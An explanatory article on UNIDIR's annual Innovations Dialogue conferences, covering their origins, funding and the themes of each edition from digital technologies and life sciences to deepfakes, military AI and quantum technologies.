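# The UNIDIR Innovations Dialogue on Emerging Technologies and Security

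## What is the Innovations Dialogue, and how did it begin?

The Innovations Dialogue is an annual conference on what new technology may mean for international security and arms control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) started it in 2019. Each year UNIDIR picks a field and brings diplomats together for a day or two with engineers, scientists, company staff and campaigners who know it. Topics so far have ranged from gene editing to artificial intelligence. The participants don't negotiate agreements, but the conference produces recorded talks and, usually, a written summary.

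UNIDIR was founded in 1980 and is based in Geneva. It is autonomous, with its own research agenda and board of trustees, and relies on donations. Its income in 2018 was about $7.5 million, some of it pledged for later years, according to the director's annual report (United Nations, 2019). The UN's regular budget supplied only $271,900 of that. Donors had tied nearly 85 per cent of the voluntary money to particular programmes and activities, so UNIDIR could not easily start a conference out of general funds and needed a donor willing to pay for it.

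### Why diplomats wanted a forum

By 2019, the UN already had many meetings on technology. Two groups were dealing with how states behave in cyberspace, and the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bodies each held technical discussions. In Geneva, states were discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the UN's working name for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

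According to UNIDIR's *Digital Technologies & International Security* (2019), the summary of the first edition, the talks on cyber issues and lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had narrow mandates, were mostly limited to technology that already existed or soon would, and had uneven contact with companies and engineers. That contact matters because private firms develop most of the technology. They build it mainly for civilian customers, but it is dual-use, meaning that armed forces can use it too. Disarmament diplomats also have treaties to look after, and they tend to put scheduled meetings ahead of watching for breakthroughs in physics or synthetic biology.

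*3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, an account of the first edition by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, makes much the same complaint as UNIDIR, that dialogue on arms control between technologists, policymakers, industry and civil society was under-developed. The agreement matters because UNIDIR had an obvious interest in finding a gap it could fill.

### How one seminar became a series

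On 5 December 2018, the UN General Assembly formally asked UNIDIR to convene a one-day informal seminar in Geneva in 2019, funded by voluntary contributions. The request was part of resolution 73/32, on the role of science and technology in international security and disarmament. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts 67 Disarmament Drafts*. On the same day, states split 119 to 46 over a resolution on cyberspace. Resolution 73/32 probably passed easily because the seminar created no commitments for states and needed no money from the regular budget.

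The Assembly had asked for one seminar, and UNIDIR itself decided to hold more. In July 2019, a month before the first edition, UNIDIR's director reported to the United Nations that the institute was starting "an annual seminar" at the Assembly's request, which is a generous reading of the text. The UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2019), resolution 74/35 of that December, welcomed the seminar and encouraged states to organise more events of the kind, but did not ask UNIDIR for a second. The Secretary-General's Agenda for Disarmament of May 2018 is a stronger basis for the later editions, because it explicitly asked UNIDIR to bring governments and other parties together over new technology. UNIDIR set up a security and technology programme in January 2019 to do that kind of work, and the programme has run the conference ever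 since.

### Format, editions and money

*Life Sciences, International Security and Disarmament* (Anand, 2020), UNIDIR's report on the second edition, lists the aims of the series: to look at benefits and risks together, to build relationships between groups that seldom meet, and to find places where early thinking about policy might help. An edition usually opens with a keynote, followed by several moderated expert panels. Anyone can register, and UNIDIR puts the recordings online. UNIDIR staff then write up the themes in reports that are not binding on states. A notice in the early reports states that the views in them are solely the authors' responsibility. The 2019 summary attributes most points only to "speakers" or "participants", so readers often can't tell how many people held a view.

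The dates and themes below follow UNIDIR (2026).

| Edition | Date | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 August | Geneva | Digital technologies and international security |
| 2020 | 20–21 August | Online | Life sciences, international security and disarmament |
| 2021 | 25 August | Geneva and online | Deepfakes, trust and international security |
| 2022 | 20 October | New York and online | AI disruption, peace and security |
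| 2023 | 27 June | Geneva and online | The impact of artificial intelligence on future battlefields |
| 2024 | 22 November | Geneva and online | Quantum technologies |
| 2025 | 24 November | Geneva and online | Neurotechnologies |
| 2026 | 11 November | Geneva | Disruption of the electromagnetic spectrum |

Germany, India, Qatar and Switzerland funded the first edition. Funding for later editions came through the security and technology programme as a whole, whose donors in 2020 were Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft. *The 2021 Innovations Dialogue Conference Report* (Anand and Bianco, 2021) lists the same donors for 2021. The European Union has also contributed since. Microsoft staff have also spoken on panels, including Ashish Jaiman and Kaja Ciglic, who were among the twenty speakers in 2021.

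### Digital technologies, 2019

The first Innovations Dialogue lasted one day and took place at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva. It opened with a fictional scenario set in the following decade, in which states race for technological supremacy, alliances shift, and the gap widens between countries that have the new technology and those that don't. The audience then split up among three rooms, each with a technical expert and a security policy specialist.

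Much of the session on quantum computing was about encryption. An ordinary computer's units of data must each be 0 or 1, while a quantum computer's can hold a combination of both. A large enough quantum computer could break many of the codes that protect data today. Quantum physics also offers new protection, since it lets two parties exchange a key in a way that reveals eavesdropping. Only a few states and companies can afford the research, which raised concern about a widening gap in strategic capability. UNIDIR also wrote that quantum computers can calculate with "a large quantity of data at once", but this is imprecise, because the dramatic speed-ups apply only to certain kinds of problems, including factoring large numbers, on which much of today's encryption relies.

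A distributed ledger (blockchain is the best-known kind) is a database that every member keeps a copy of. New entries are added in blocks, and cryptography links each block to the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. This is attractive for arms control because the members don't need to trust each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states declare their transfers of certain chemicals, and the two sides' declarations sometimes contradict each other. A shared ledger could reveal such mismatches sooner, but it cannot establish that an entry was true to begin with. UNIDIR acknowledged this limit, which seems serious because inspectors worry most about states that make false declarations.

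The third room dealt with the Internet of Things, everyday and industrial objects with sensors and a network connection. An army can use them to track temperature and humidity in an ammunition store. But for years most common devices lacked basic security and offered no way to patch known flaws, and attackers have used networks of hijacked devices to attack online services and critical infrastructure.

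One session was devoted to the security implications of artificial intelligence "beyond weapon systems". The CCW talks had begun to consider AI in weapons, but nobody had yet held a sustained discussion of AI in other areas, which for this session meant cyber conflict, strategic command and control, and the analysis of data for strategic decisions. The speakers were Kobi Leins of the University of Melbourne and Arun Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The advice from the session was to discuss data, sensors, algorithms and actuators (components that act on the physical world, such as motors) separately instead of treating AI as a single technology.

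This matters in practice because each part raises a different question for a government. UNIDIR gives the example of a transport department that collects data on traffic and vehicle registrations and sells it without consulting the ministries that might have seen a security problem. Rules about weapons would not cover such a sale. The session's other recommendation, which followed from this, was that governments should understand what their data can do before rushing to buy or regulate AI "solutions".

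Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave the keynote by video link. She warned that UN processes may move too slowly to produce rules in time, and said that regular contact with the people who build the technology is one way to keep up. She also wanted diplomats to look harder at existing disarmament tools before proposing new ones. And she thought people in her field spent so much time on the "dark side" of technology that they forgot how often it had helped disarmament.

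In the discussion with her, participants cautioned against the idea that any one innovation "changes everything", and several preferred to examine concrete uses, where the benefits and practical difficulties are easier to see. UNIDIR blamed films and media hype for much of the confusion. It also disliked talk of an arms race in digital technology and preferred to compare it to a marathon, since the major breakthroughs would unfold over decades. That estimate may be right for quantum computing, but AI has moved faster.

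UNIDIR also conceded that praise for multi-stakeholder dialogue, its own format, "borders on cliché" and that adding parties can hinder a discussion.

Project Ploughshares put clearer definitions first among the day's lessons. It said that experts and policymakers were misunderstanding each other, and that even brief definitions would help them make sure they meant the same technology and the same aspect of it. One panellist had remarked that some policymakers treat AI as a magic bullet. Policy analysts wanted a simple primer, and UNIDIR was preparing primers on the three tech-track subjects. The point about definitions still holds, since states have not yet agreed on a definition of LAWS.

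The same account covers cybersecurity at length, including the risk that hackers could get into old components of nuclear weapon systems, which engineers designed decades ago with other dangers in mind. It also lists people who should take part in the discussion: environmental advocates, especially young ones, and technology workers who object to the possible military use of their work.

### Life sciences, 2020

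UNIDIR held the second edition online, over two half-days in the first summer of the COVID-19 pandemic. It organized the technical panels around three stages in making a biological weapon: creation, production and delivery.

Creation meant gene editing, above all CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can add or remove a short stretch. Anand reports fears that gene editing could make known warfare agents cheaper and easier to modify, bring back old pathogens, and produce new ones with functions never seen before. The second fear had precedents in synthetic biology. Scientists had already built the poliovirus from scratch using public sequence data, and Canadian researchers had synthesised a very close relative of smallpox. Anand offers no actual case of the third, which includes pathogens aimed at particular ethnic groups.

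The panel's sharpest point was that most export control lists name organisms, while gene editors work with parts of organisms. A gene that does the same harm as one in a listed virus may occur in an unlisted virus, and editing can even turn the unlisted sequence into the listed one. In practice, the company that makes a piece of DNA to order often has to decide whether it is dangerous. Many of these companies screen their orders and customers, but in 2017 a team at iGEM, an annual student competition in genetic engineering, showed that it could disguise a hazardous sequence to get it past the screening software.

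In discussing production, the panel looked at two ways biology was leaving the traditional laboratory. The first was a do-it-yourself biology movement, which had opened more than a hundred community laboratories worldwide since 2010. These laboratories are fairly easy to find and have had a code of conduct since 2011, but people working alone in garages may not belong to any network. The second was "cloud labs", a smaller and newer business in which customers order experiments over the internet and robots carry them out. Once a customer has access, the company may not know what experiment it is running.

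The discussion of delivery focused on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of a billionth of a metre. Particles of that size carry medicines into cells very efficiently, and they could carry toxins the same way. Some substances that are harmless in bulk may also become toxic at that scale, and one suggestion was that the Chemical Weapons Convention should list materials to prohibit in that form.

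The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which had 183 parties at the time, already bans hostile use of any virus, bacterium or toxin, natural or artificial. It is debatable whether it covers wholly synthetic constructs that only imitate DNA. Participants saw no sense in a new treaty for every invention and preferred to strengthen what already existed. They proposed a collective review of scientific advances, which each state had so far reviewed alone, and a voluntary code of ethics modelled on one drawn up by chemists. They also suggested a system of verification and inspection, which the convention lacks but the chemical weapons treaty has. This is a far bigger request than the other two, as states spent years negotiating over such a system and gave up in 2001.

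### Deepfakes, 2021

UNIDIR returned to Geneva for the third edition, which also had an online audience, and nearly 1,000 people took part. A deepfake is a video, image, sound recording or text made or altered with machine learning to deceive.

Anand and Bianco explain the oldest method, the face swap. It uses two kinds of neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples). An encoder turns a picture of a face into a compact description, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from that description. Suppose someone wants to put B's face on A's body. Both people share one encoder, so it learns to record what any face has, such as expression, pose and lighting. Each person also has a separate decoder, which learns to supply that person's identity. To make the fake, one passes a frame of A through the shared encoder and gives the result to B's decoder, which produces a picture of B's face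 with A's expression, pose and lighting. Repeating this for each frame makes a video.

Other methods let a performer control a person's face in an existing video, or match the mouth to a new soundtrack. To create images of people who do not exist, engineers used two competing networks. One generates pictures, the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. For text, the panel looked at GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI language models that write by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers at Georgetown University had tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks and found it capable with some human curation, and better at writing slanted material than neutral material. In 2021 GPT-3 was open only to vetted users, but far stronger language models are now everyday tools, and newer systems generate video with matching speech from a written prompt.

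Most of the known harm in 2021 fell on individuals, above all on women whose faces appeared in fake pornography without their consent. The panel on security asked what would happen if the practice moved up to states, as hacking had done before it. There was some evidence for the lower rungs of that ladder. In 2019 criminals had allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, and an employee transferred more than €200,000. The military scenarios were hypothetical:

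- A fake report that one nuclear-armed state has put its arsenal on high alert leads others to do the same.
- A government doctors satellite images to accuse a rival of breaking an arms control treaty.
- A government that really has broken one dismisses the genuine images as fakes.

The last of these is a case of the "liar's dividend," in which a guilty party can deny authentic evidence because people know that convincing fakes exist. This was arguably the best-supported danger of the day, because it needs no technical skill and had already happened. Some people had claimed that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake, although few believed them.

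Anand and Bianco concede that there were few public examples of large-scale harm, but they are less careful with forecasts. They attribute to "experts" the prediction that 90 to 95 per cent of online video will be synthetic by the end of the decade, but cite only the conference's own keynote speaker, the author Nina Schick. Participants had warned against this sort of forecasting two years earlier.

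The first countermeasure was detection software, which can look for traces left by the forger's tools, such as odd blinking, a blurred edge where two faces meet, or earrings that do not match. In text, it can look for wording that is too predictable, since people write more randomly than machines do. But a forger can train the next model to avoid the traces that detectors look for, and speakers expected neither side to gain a lasting advantage.

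Provenance schemes instead authenticate genuine material. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, was then developing a scheme in which the publisher attaches a record of how, when and by whom a file was made. The record includes a hash, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and the publisher signs the whole package with a digital key. A reader's browser can then check the signature to confirm where the file came from. But editing can strip the record out, and an honest source may have good reason to stay anonymous, so a missing signature does not prove that a file is fake.

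The remaining options were education and rules. South Korea had made it a crime to produce or distribute fake pornography of people who had not consented, and California had banned deepfakes of political candidates in the 60 days before an election. Such laws apply only within a jurisdiction, and the forger may be outside it. The large platforms mostly labelled synthetic material and removed it only when it was both deceptive and likely to cause harm. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University pointed out that a doctored satellite image might not meet those criteria for removal because it poses little threat to ordinary users, though it could be among the most dangerous fakes for international security.

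There was no coordinated international effort on deepfakes, and Anand and Bianco thought such an effort would first require international structures for governing AI in general. UNIDIR devoted the next two editions of the Dialogue to AI.

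## What did the 2022 and 2023 editions say about military AI?

UNIDIR held the fourth edition, a one-day event, in New York in October 2022. The conference report, *AI Disruption, Peace & Security* (Anand and He, 2023), counts 26 speakers of 15 nationalities and nearly 1,700 participants. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2023) gives the audience as "over 1,500". Both figures include in-person and online attendees, so neither is a good guide to how many people stayed for the whole day.

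The 2019 edition had one session on AI beyond weapon systems. The 2022 edition spent most of a day on the subject, including intelligence, planning, training and logistics. Its results should be read with the date in mind, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks later. The conference report's example of an impressive AI system is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to the report, AI was becoming good at narrow, repeatable tasks with clear criteria for success but remained brittle in messy surroundings such as a city street. Anand and He thought the field was "possibly" moving towards more general systems, which turned out to be too cautious.

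### How an AI system comes to be biased

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, explained machine learning by comparing it to baking bread. A rule-based algorithm is like a recipe that fixes the ingredients, quantities and oven temperature. A learning algorithm learns from experience what makes a good loaf, by trying different combinations and keeping the ones that people preferred. People therefore have to decide which loaves count as a success, whether the algorithm has been trained on enough loaves to bake on its own, and whether to trust it with a different kind of bread.

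Those decisions are one source of bias. Anand and He use a 1996 scheme by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum that divides bias into three types: pre-existing, technical and emergent.

Pre-existing bias is in the data before anyone trains a system on it. A self-driving car may fail to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair because its training pictures included no wheelchairs. A weapon could similarly fail to recognise a soldier too badly wounded to fight, whom it may be unlawful to attack. Sometimes nobody has data for the terrain or weather in which an army will use the system. Even a perfectly accurate data set reflects the prejudices of the world it records. Early tests of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, showed that it tended to produce images of white men and overly sexualised images of women.

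Emergent bias appears only once people start using the system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to pick up slang from Twitter users, also picked up their racism in less than a day. Anand and He add two human failings, automation bias and algorithmic aversion. Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine even when correct, contradictory information is available. Algorithmic aversion means ignoring a machine's useful output.

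Technical bias comes from the design, including the designers' definition of success. Anand and He's example is an autonomous weapon that sorts people into civilians and combatants. Its designers could define success as never mistaking a civilian for a combatant, or as never mistaking a combatant for a civilian. Unless the system is perfect, it may not be able to meet both standards.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people pass a sensor, 900 of them civilians and 100 combatants. The system scores each person from 0 to 100 on how much they resemble a combatant, and it labels everyone above a cut-off a combatant. The two groups' scores overlap because some civilians carry tools that look like rifles and some combatants wear ordinary clothes.

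| Cut-off (illustration) | Civilians labelled combatants | Combatants labelled civilians | Share of "combatant" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 360 of 900 | 1 of 100 | 78% |
| 50 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 9 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 13% |

Moving the cut-off from 50 to 80 spares 81 civilians and lets 30 more combatants through. Either error is easy to eliminate alone. A system that labels everyone a civilian never misclassifies a civilian, but it is useless because it identifies no combatants. A better sensor would reduce the overlap and improve the results at every cut-off in the table, but while any overlap remains, someone has to choose a cut-off.

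The last column also depends on the mix of civilians and combatants in the crowd. With 990 civilians and 10 combatants, a cut-off of 50 would produce 99 wrong "combatant" labels and 9 right ones. About eleven in twelve of those labels would be wrong, even though the system's error rates for each group are the same as before. A developer who reports only that the system "catches 90 per cent of combatants" therefore tells a commander very little about how often a "combatant" label is right.

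Anand and He write that designers must decide which goal to put first and why, but don't suggest an answer. The law of war partly answers the question, since the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. That favours a high cut-off but doesn't specify how high. "Bias" is also a slightly odd name for the problem, because the same choice would arise in a system that treated every group of civilians alike.

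### What armies hoped to gain

Margarita Konaev of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, said that armed forces want speed, coordination, survivability and precision from AI.

Speed means completing the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting more quickly, in the hope of staying ahead of an opponent. Anand and He warn that this could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation. If each side's systems react within seconds, people may have no time to find out that an alarm was false.

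On a complicated battlefield, the AI systems of 2022 might have been less accurate than people. They were meant to improve precision by searching images from many sensors and picking out targets, but they made mistakes, and an enemy could fool or hack them. Anand and He also see a tension within the goal of precision, because the complex systems that perform best and adapt during an operation tend to be the hardest to understand and predict. This weakens the common argument that military AI will correct for human bias and emotion under pressure, as does the fact that a biased system can repeat the same human error at scale.

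Coordination concerns communications and logistics, where AI could help forces fighting in several places at once to work together. Survivability comes from sending machines where people can't operate or would probably die, such as areas that an enemy's defences have closed off. The machines can also be smaller and more agile. Anand and He don't pair either benefit with a specific risk, which is a gap because both have plausible ones. Hackers would have good reason to attack a network that coordinates everything, and a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to use force.

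Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory advised governments writing military AI strategies. She said that training an algorithm for one objective means not training it for another, so engineers need guidance on which to prefer. Because innovation is uncertain, governments also need ways to spot risks and provide redress. Finally, she said that "not every nail needs an AI-enabled hammer". This last point is the most useful of the three, since a defence ministry that follows it must show that a problem needs AI before buying any.

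### "Rudimentary and not at scale"

The conference report acknowledged that military uses of AI at the time were perhaps groundbreaking, since nobody had attempted them before. The most prominent use was collecting and analysing intelligence. Armed forces were also exploring AI for cyber defence, influence operations and combat simulations, but its value in actual fighting was "still unproven". Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said one reason for the slow pace was that an army typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a technology to fully deploying it. He said even the fastest new procedures would take at least two years because of safety standards, training and manuals.

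The description was out of date within four years. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage, so it grew out of the intelligence work that Anand and He listed first.

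One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). No one has publicly established how much the system contributed, and an outdated target file can lead to a deadly strike even without AI.

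If the officials are right, the 2022 speakers had described two of the failures, automation bias and data that didn't match the place where the army used it. The discussion of speed was less prescient, because it concentrated on escalation between states and included little about whether people can properly check each target when a system supplies hundreds a day.

### Cyber, biological and nuclear uses

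Another panel took AI through several domains of warfare. The programme promised outer space too, but the conference report covers only three.

Alexander Liskin of the security company Kaspersky said AI was already highly effective in cyber defence. It sorted through large numbers of automatic alerts so analysts could focus on the serious ones. In 2022 it was still largely unclear how attackers were using AI, apart from deepfakes in disinformation campaigns, which the previous edition had covered. AI was expected to let attackers launch more targeted attacks, faster and in greater numbers. Defenders who rely on AI also have a new weakness, since attackers can hack the AI itself.

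Eleonore Pauwels of the Global Center on Cooperative Security discussed biology, building on the 2020 edition. AI can model what genes and proteins do, which helps in finding drugs and in understanding why a virus spreads easily or why some populations are more susceptible to it. It can also help detect illicit orders for synthetic genes. But users could now automate or outsource nearly every stage of the work, from design to production, which gives people outside governments knowledge that has hostile uses. Anand and He cite research from that year on how people could misuse drug-discovery software to design new biological and chemical agents. They assume an actor "with enough expertise", so in their account AI makes such misuse easier but doesn't remove the need for expertise.

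The nuclear discussion, with Li Bin of Tsinghua University and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, covered how an improvement in one country's surveillance can leave both it and its rival less secure, even if the software works perfectly. States were developing AI, and in some cases already deploying it, for early warning and for finding an enemy's nuclear forces. A state that can locate its rival's missiles may feel safer, but the rival then has to worry that a first strike could destroy those missiles, which gives it a reason to launch early in a crisis.

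Anand and He report that nuclear experts generally agreed that people should make the critical decisions in nuclear command and control, but still debated which lesser decisions a machine could take. Those lesser decisions matter a great deal, because a person who has only minutes to decide on a launch depends on what the warning system has selected and summarised. AI could also help monitor whether states comply with nuclear treaties.

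The panel proposed involving companies and scientists, keeping appropriate human control over military systems, managing the transfer of dual-use knowledge, and testing and monitoring. These remedies were general, and most people could agree to them, partly because they leave open hard questions such as how much control is "appropriate".

### AI for peacebuilding

UNIDIR also held a panel on using AI to prevent and end wars. The main example was Remesh, a company whose software the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs had been trying out since 2019. Up to 1,000 people join an anonymous conversation on their phones, in their own dialect. They answer multiple-choice and open questions, then say how much they agree with some of the other people's replies. Within a few minutes, the software identifies the most popular proposals and shows how support varies between demographic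 groups. A mediator can then see when a minority objects to something most people like, which a survey average would hide.

The UN had held such dialogues about Syria, Libya and Yemen. In 2020 the office of its envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis, a third of them women, about the peace process. This is a cheap way to hear from people who would never take part in the talks. But people with a working phone and an interest in the negotiations are not a representative sample of Yemenis, and Anand and He give no case in which the results changed what negotiators did. They list practical obstacles, including power cuts, the price of devices and poor internet connections. People in a conflict may also distrust software that analyses what they write online, because they see it as mass surveillance.

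### Responsible AI

The last two panels were about Responsible AI, an approach that starts from principles such as fairness, reliability and accountability and tries to apply them at every stage of a system's life, from research to maintenance. Many such principles already existed. In 2021, for example, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. But principles can conflict, for instance when the most accurate system is also the hardest to understand, and engineers need more specific instructions. The panels therefore spent much of their time on how organisations turn principles into procedures.

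The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and later published a plan for carrying them out. The plan contains more than 60 lines of effort under six headings: governance, soldiers' trust in their equipment, acquisition, requirements validation, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. It assigns each line of effort to a part of the department. It also lists tools, such as standard AI language for contracts and tests that can detect deliberate attacks on a system and a gradual decline in its performance.

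Microsoft described a hub-and-spoke arrangement. At the hub, an Office of Responsible AI sets policy and checks compliance, a committee of senior scientists and engineers advises on research, and another group builds tools for the engineering teams. The spokes are "champions" in engineering and sales teams who promote the rules there. An internal standard requires each team to assess the impact of its system and document why it suits its intended use. If a system could threaten human rights, affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or cause physical or psychological injury, the team must report it to a special office for further review.

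Sony had gone further in one respect, by making an ethics assessment compulsory in quality management for its electronics. It checks at every stage of development, because some faults in design or data can't be fixed at the end.

These procedures are more concrete than most of what the conference produced, but the evidence for them came largely from the organisations themselves. Anand and He don't report how many projects the Pentagon or Microsoft had changed or stopped because of the procedures. Microsoft was also still a donor to the UNIDIR programme that ran the conference.

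The conference report presents Responsible AI as a way to build trust, and trust as a way to get AI adopted rapidly. It says leaders should explain that the approach enables adoption "rather than restricts it". This may well be the best way to persuade generals to accept testing, but it prepares them poorly for a case in which testing shows that the army should not use the system at all.

### The 2023 edition

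By the next edition, on 27 June 2023, large language models had made AI a political priority. UNIDIR moved the conference back to Geneva and narrowed its subject to AI on the battlefield. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024) puts the audience at over 2,000, the largest yet. It also describes UNIDIR's work that year on the wider military implications of AI as the first "within the United Nations context". That claim is hard to reconcile with UNIDIR's 2019 and 2022 conferences.

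The main written record of the day is its programme, UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2023* (2023), which lists the speakers and topics but doesn't record what anyone said. It shows a change in speakers from the 2022 edition, which had relied on researchers, companies and officials and included few people from armed forces. The 2023 panels followed the way armed forces divide up their work.

- The land warfare panel put a Japanese army colonel beside a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an engineer from South Korea's aerospace research institute and a researcher from an American think tank.
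- Naval warfare had a Brazilian commander, a former Indian naval officer, a legal officer from the Australian defence department, an Australian analyst and an engineer from the arms maker Israel Aerospace Industries.
- For air warfare, UNIDIR invited the head of Airbus's work on the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter project, and a German defence ministry official who was planning the same project. An Israeli security researcher and William Boothby, an honorary professor at the Australian National University, joined them.
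- A panel on "new domains" dealt with cyberspace, outer space and the "cognitive" domain, meaning efforts to influence what people perceive and believe. Its speakers came from Microsoft, the satellite company OneWeb and the Russian International Affairs Council.

This mix was useful because people who buy, build and operate weapons know things about them that diplomats don't, and lawyers could question them in public. But a manufacturer and its customer are probably less critical of their own aircraft than others would be.

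The closing panel discussed whether states needed a "regular institutional dialogue" on military AI, a phrase diplomats already used in the UN's talks on cybersecurity, and what form and purpose it should have or what the alternatives were. The panellists were Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief who had given the 2019 keynote, and officials from the United Arab Emirates, the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Netherlands had hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI that February, and South Korea was due to host the second, so two of the four governments were already supporting a separate process outside the UN. No Chinese or Russian official was on the panel, although any dialogue without those two countries would leave out much of the world's military AI.

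*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023), by Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sets out the alternatives more clearly. He wrote it about two weeks after the conference, without referring to the event. The simplest option was a single new body for AI and arms control, open to companies and civil society, but many states would say they had enough bodies already. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, could set up a committee, but it could hardly agree on anything. States could also widen the CCW talks beyond LAWS, though in a decade those talks had produced 11 guiding principles and no agreement to negotiate a treaty. Cleobury thought a working group under the General Assembly was more realistic, although it would take a few years to start.

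States could also keep meeting at summits. The Dutch summit had called for more dialogue on military AI but had not said where it should take place, apart from promising another summit in Seoul. Cleobury expected the major military powers to resist early regulation in any venue, for fear of stifling innovation and limiting their own freedom of action.

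## What have the editions since 2024 examined, and where does AI come in?

After two years on AI, UNIDIR devoted the 2024 edition to quantum technologies. It held the event in Geneva on 22 November with the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that looks for scientific advances diplomats will have to deal with later. The 2024 edition had five panels, whereas the 2019 edition had spent one session on quantum computing. The speakers included people who sell the technology, among them a co-founder of the quantum computer maker IonQ.

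### Quantum technologies, 2024

*2024 Innovations Dialogue*, Cho's conference report, covers quantum computing, communication and sensing. The main military worry about quantum computing is its threat to encryption, a subject that also took up much of the 2019 session. No ordinary computer can work out two large prime numbers from their 600-digit product in any useful time. A large quantum computer could, and its owner might then be able to read military messages or break into critical infrastructure protected the same way.

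The response is post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption based on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. The US standards agency NIST published its first three standards for it in August 2024. Armies need to switch before a large quantum computer exists, because an enemy can record messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose an army needs 10 years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for 20 years, and a large quantum computer arrives in 15. A message sent just before the changeover would have to stay secret until year 30, but the enemy could read it in year 15.

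Another defence is quantum key distribution, a method of exchanging keys that had come up in 2019. It reveals eavesdropping because anyone who measures the particles of light that carry the key disturbs them. Cho reports that some government networks and financial institutions already use the method and that it has "demonstrated its effectiveness". The US National Security Agency, however, doesn't recommend it for national security systems, partly because it needs special hardware and doesn't prove who is at the other end of the connection. One of the panellists, Gregoire Ribordy, runs ID Quantique, which sells the equipment.

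Quantum sensors may matter to armed forces sooner than quantum computers do. They measure things like magnetic fields very precisely, often by observing how atoms respond. If an enemy jammed satellite navigation, an aircraft could work out its position by comparing such readings with a map of small variations in the Earth's magnetic field. However, the sensors are difficult to produce in quantity and to operate outside a laboratory. Speakers also hoped sensors could help inspectors verify arms control agreements without entering a facility, but Cho gives no example of anyone trying this.

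Another panel discussed unequal access. Most of the experts and equipment are in rich countries, and even those countries depend on a few suppliers for materials such as germanium, indium and helium-3. Companies let outsiders use early quantum computers through the cloud, but export controls and high costs still shut out many regions. The remedies included regional research hubs and a UNESCO programme that lets scientists in Africa operate laboratory equipment remotely, so they don't have to emigrate to do advanced work.

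These hopes conflict with another worry speakers raised that day, that cloud services would let armed groups use quantum computers they could never build. Speakers suggested licensing both providers and users. But blind quantum computing lets a customer run a calculation without revealing it to the machine's owner, which would make licence terms hard to enforce. Rules strict enough to keep out a hostile group would also probably exclude some of the laboratories that the access panel wanted to help.

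### What quantum governance could learn from AI

In 2024, speakers cited AI mainly as a warning. They thought governments risked being as unprepared for quantum technologies as they had been for AI, whose governance had been late and fragmented. They wanted developers to consider ethics and safeguards early and governments to connect separate discussions. They also pointed out that the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement UN member states had adopted two months earlier, covered quantum technologies only under the general heading of emerging technologies.

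Starting early is sensible advice, but military AI isn't a clear example of starting late. The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, when such weapons were mostly a future prospect. Much of the delay since then came from disagreement about whether to have new rules at all. Talks on quantum technology could face the same disagreement however early they begin.

Cho's recommendations only partly address fragmentation. Cho suggests using existing UN forums and analysing each application separately, since a threat to encryption and a new tool for chemistry raise different questions, but also suggests a "comprehensive and inclusive" framework for the whole field. Using existing forums is more practical, because the UN's cybersecurity talks had already begun to cover quantum threats. However, it would spread the subject over several bodies, which is roughly what speakers disliked about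 the handling of AI.

The comparison has other limits. The access panel warned against assuming that the ethical problems of quantum technology mirror those of AI. Quantum technology may also be easier to control than AI for now. Trained AI models are easy to copy, while many quantum computers need cooling to near absolute zero and are too large and complex for most armed groups to acquire. Cloud access makes control harder, but a government can still regulate the provider.

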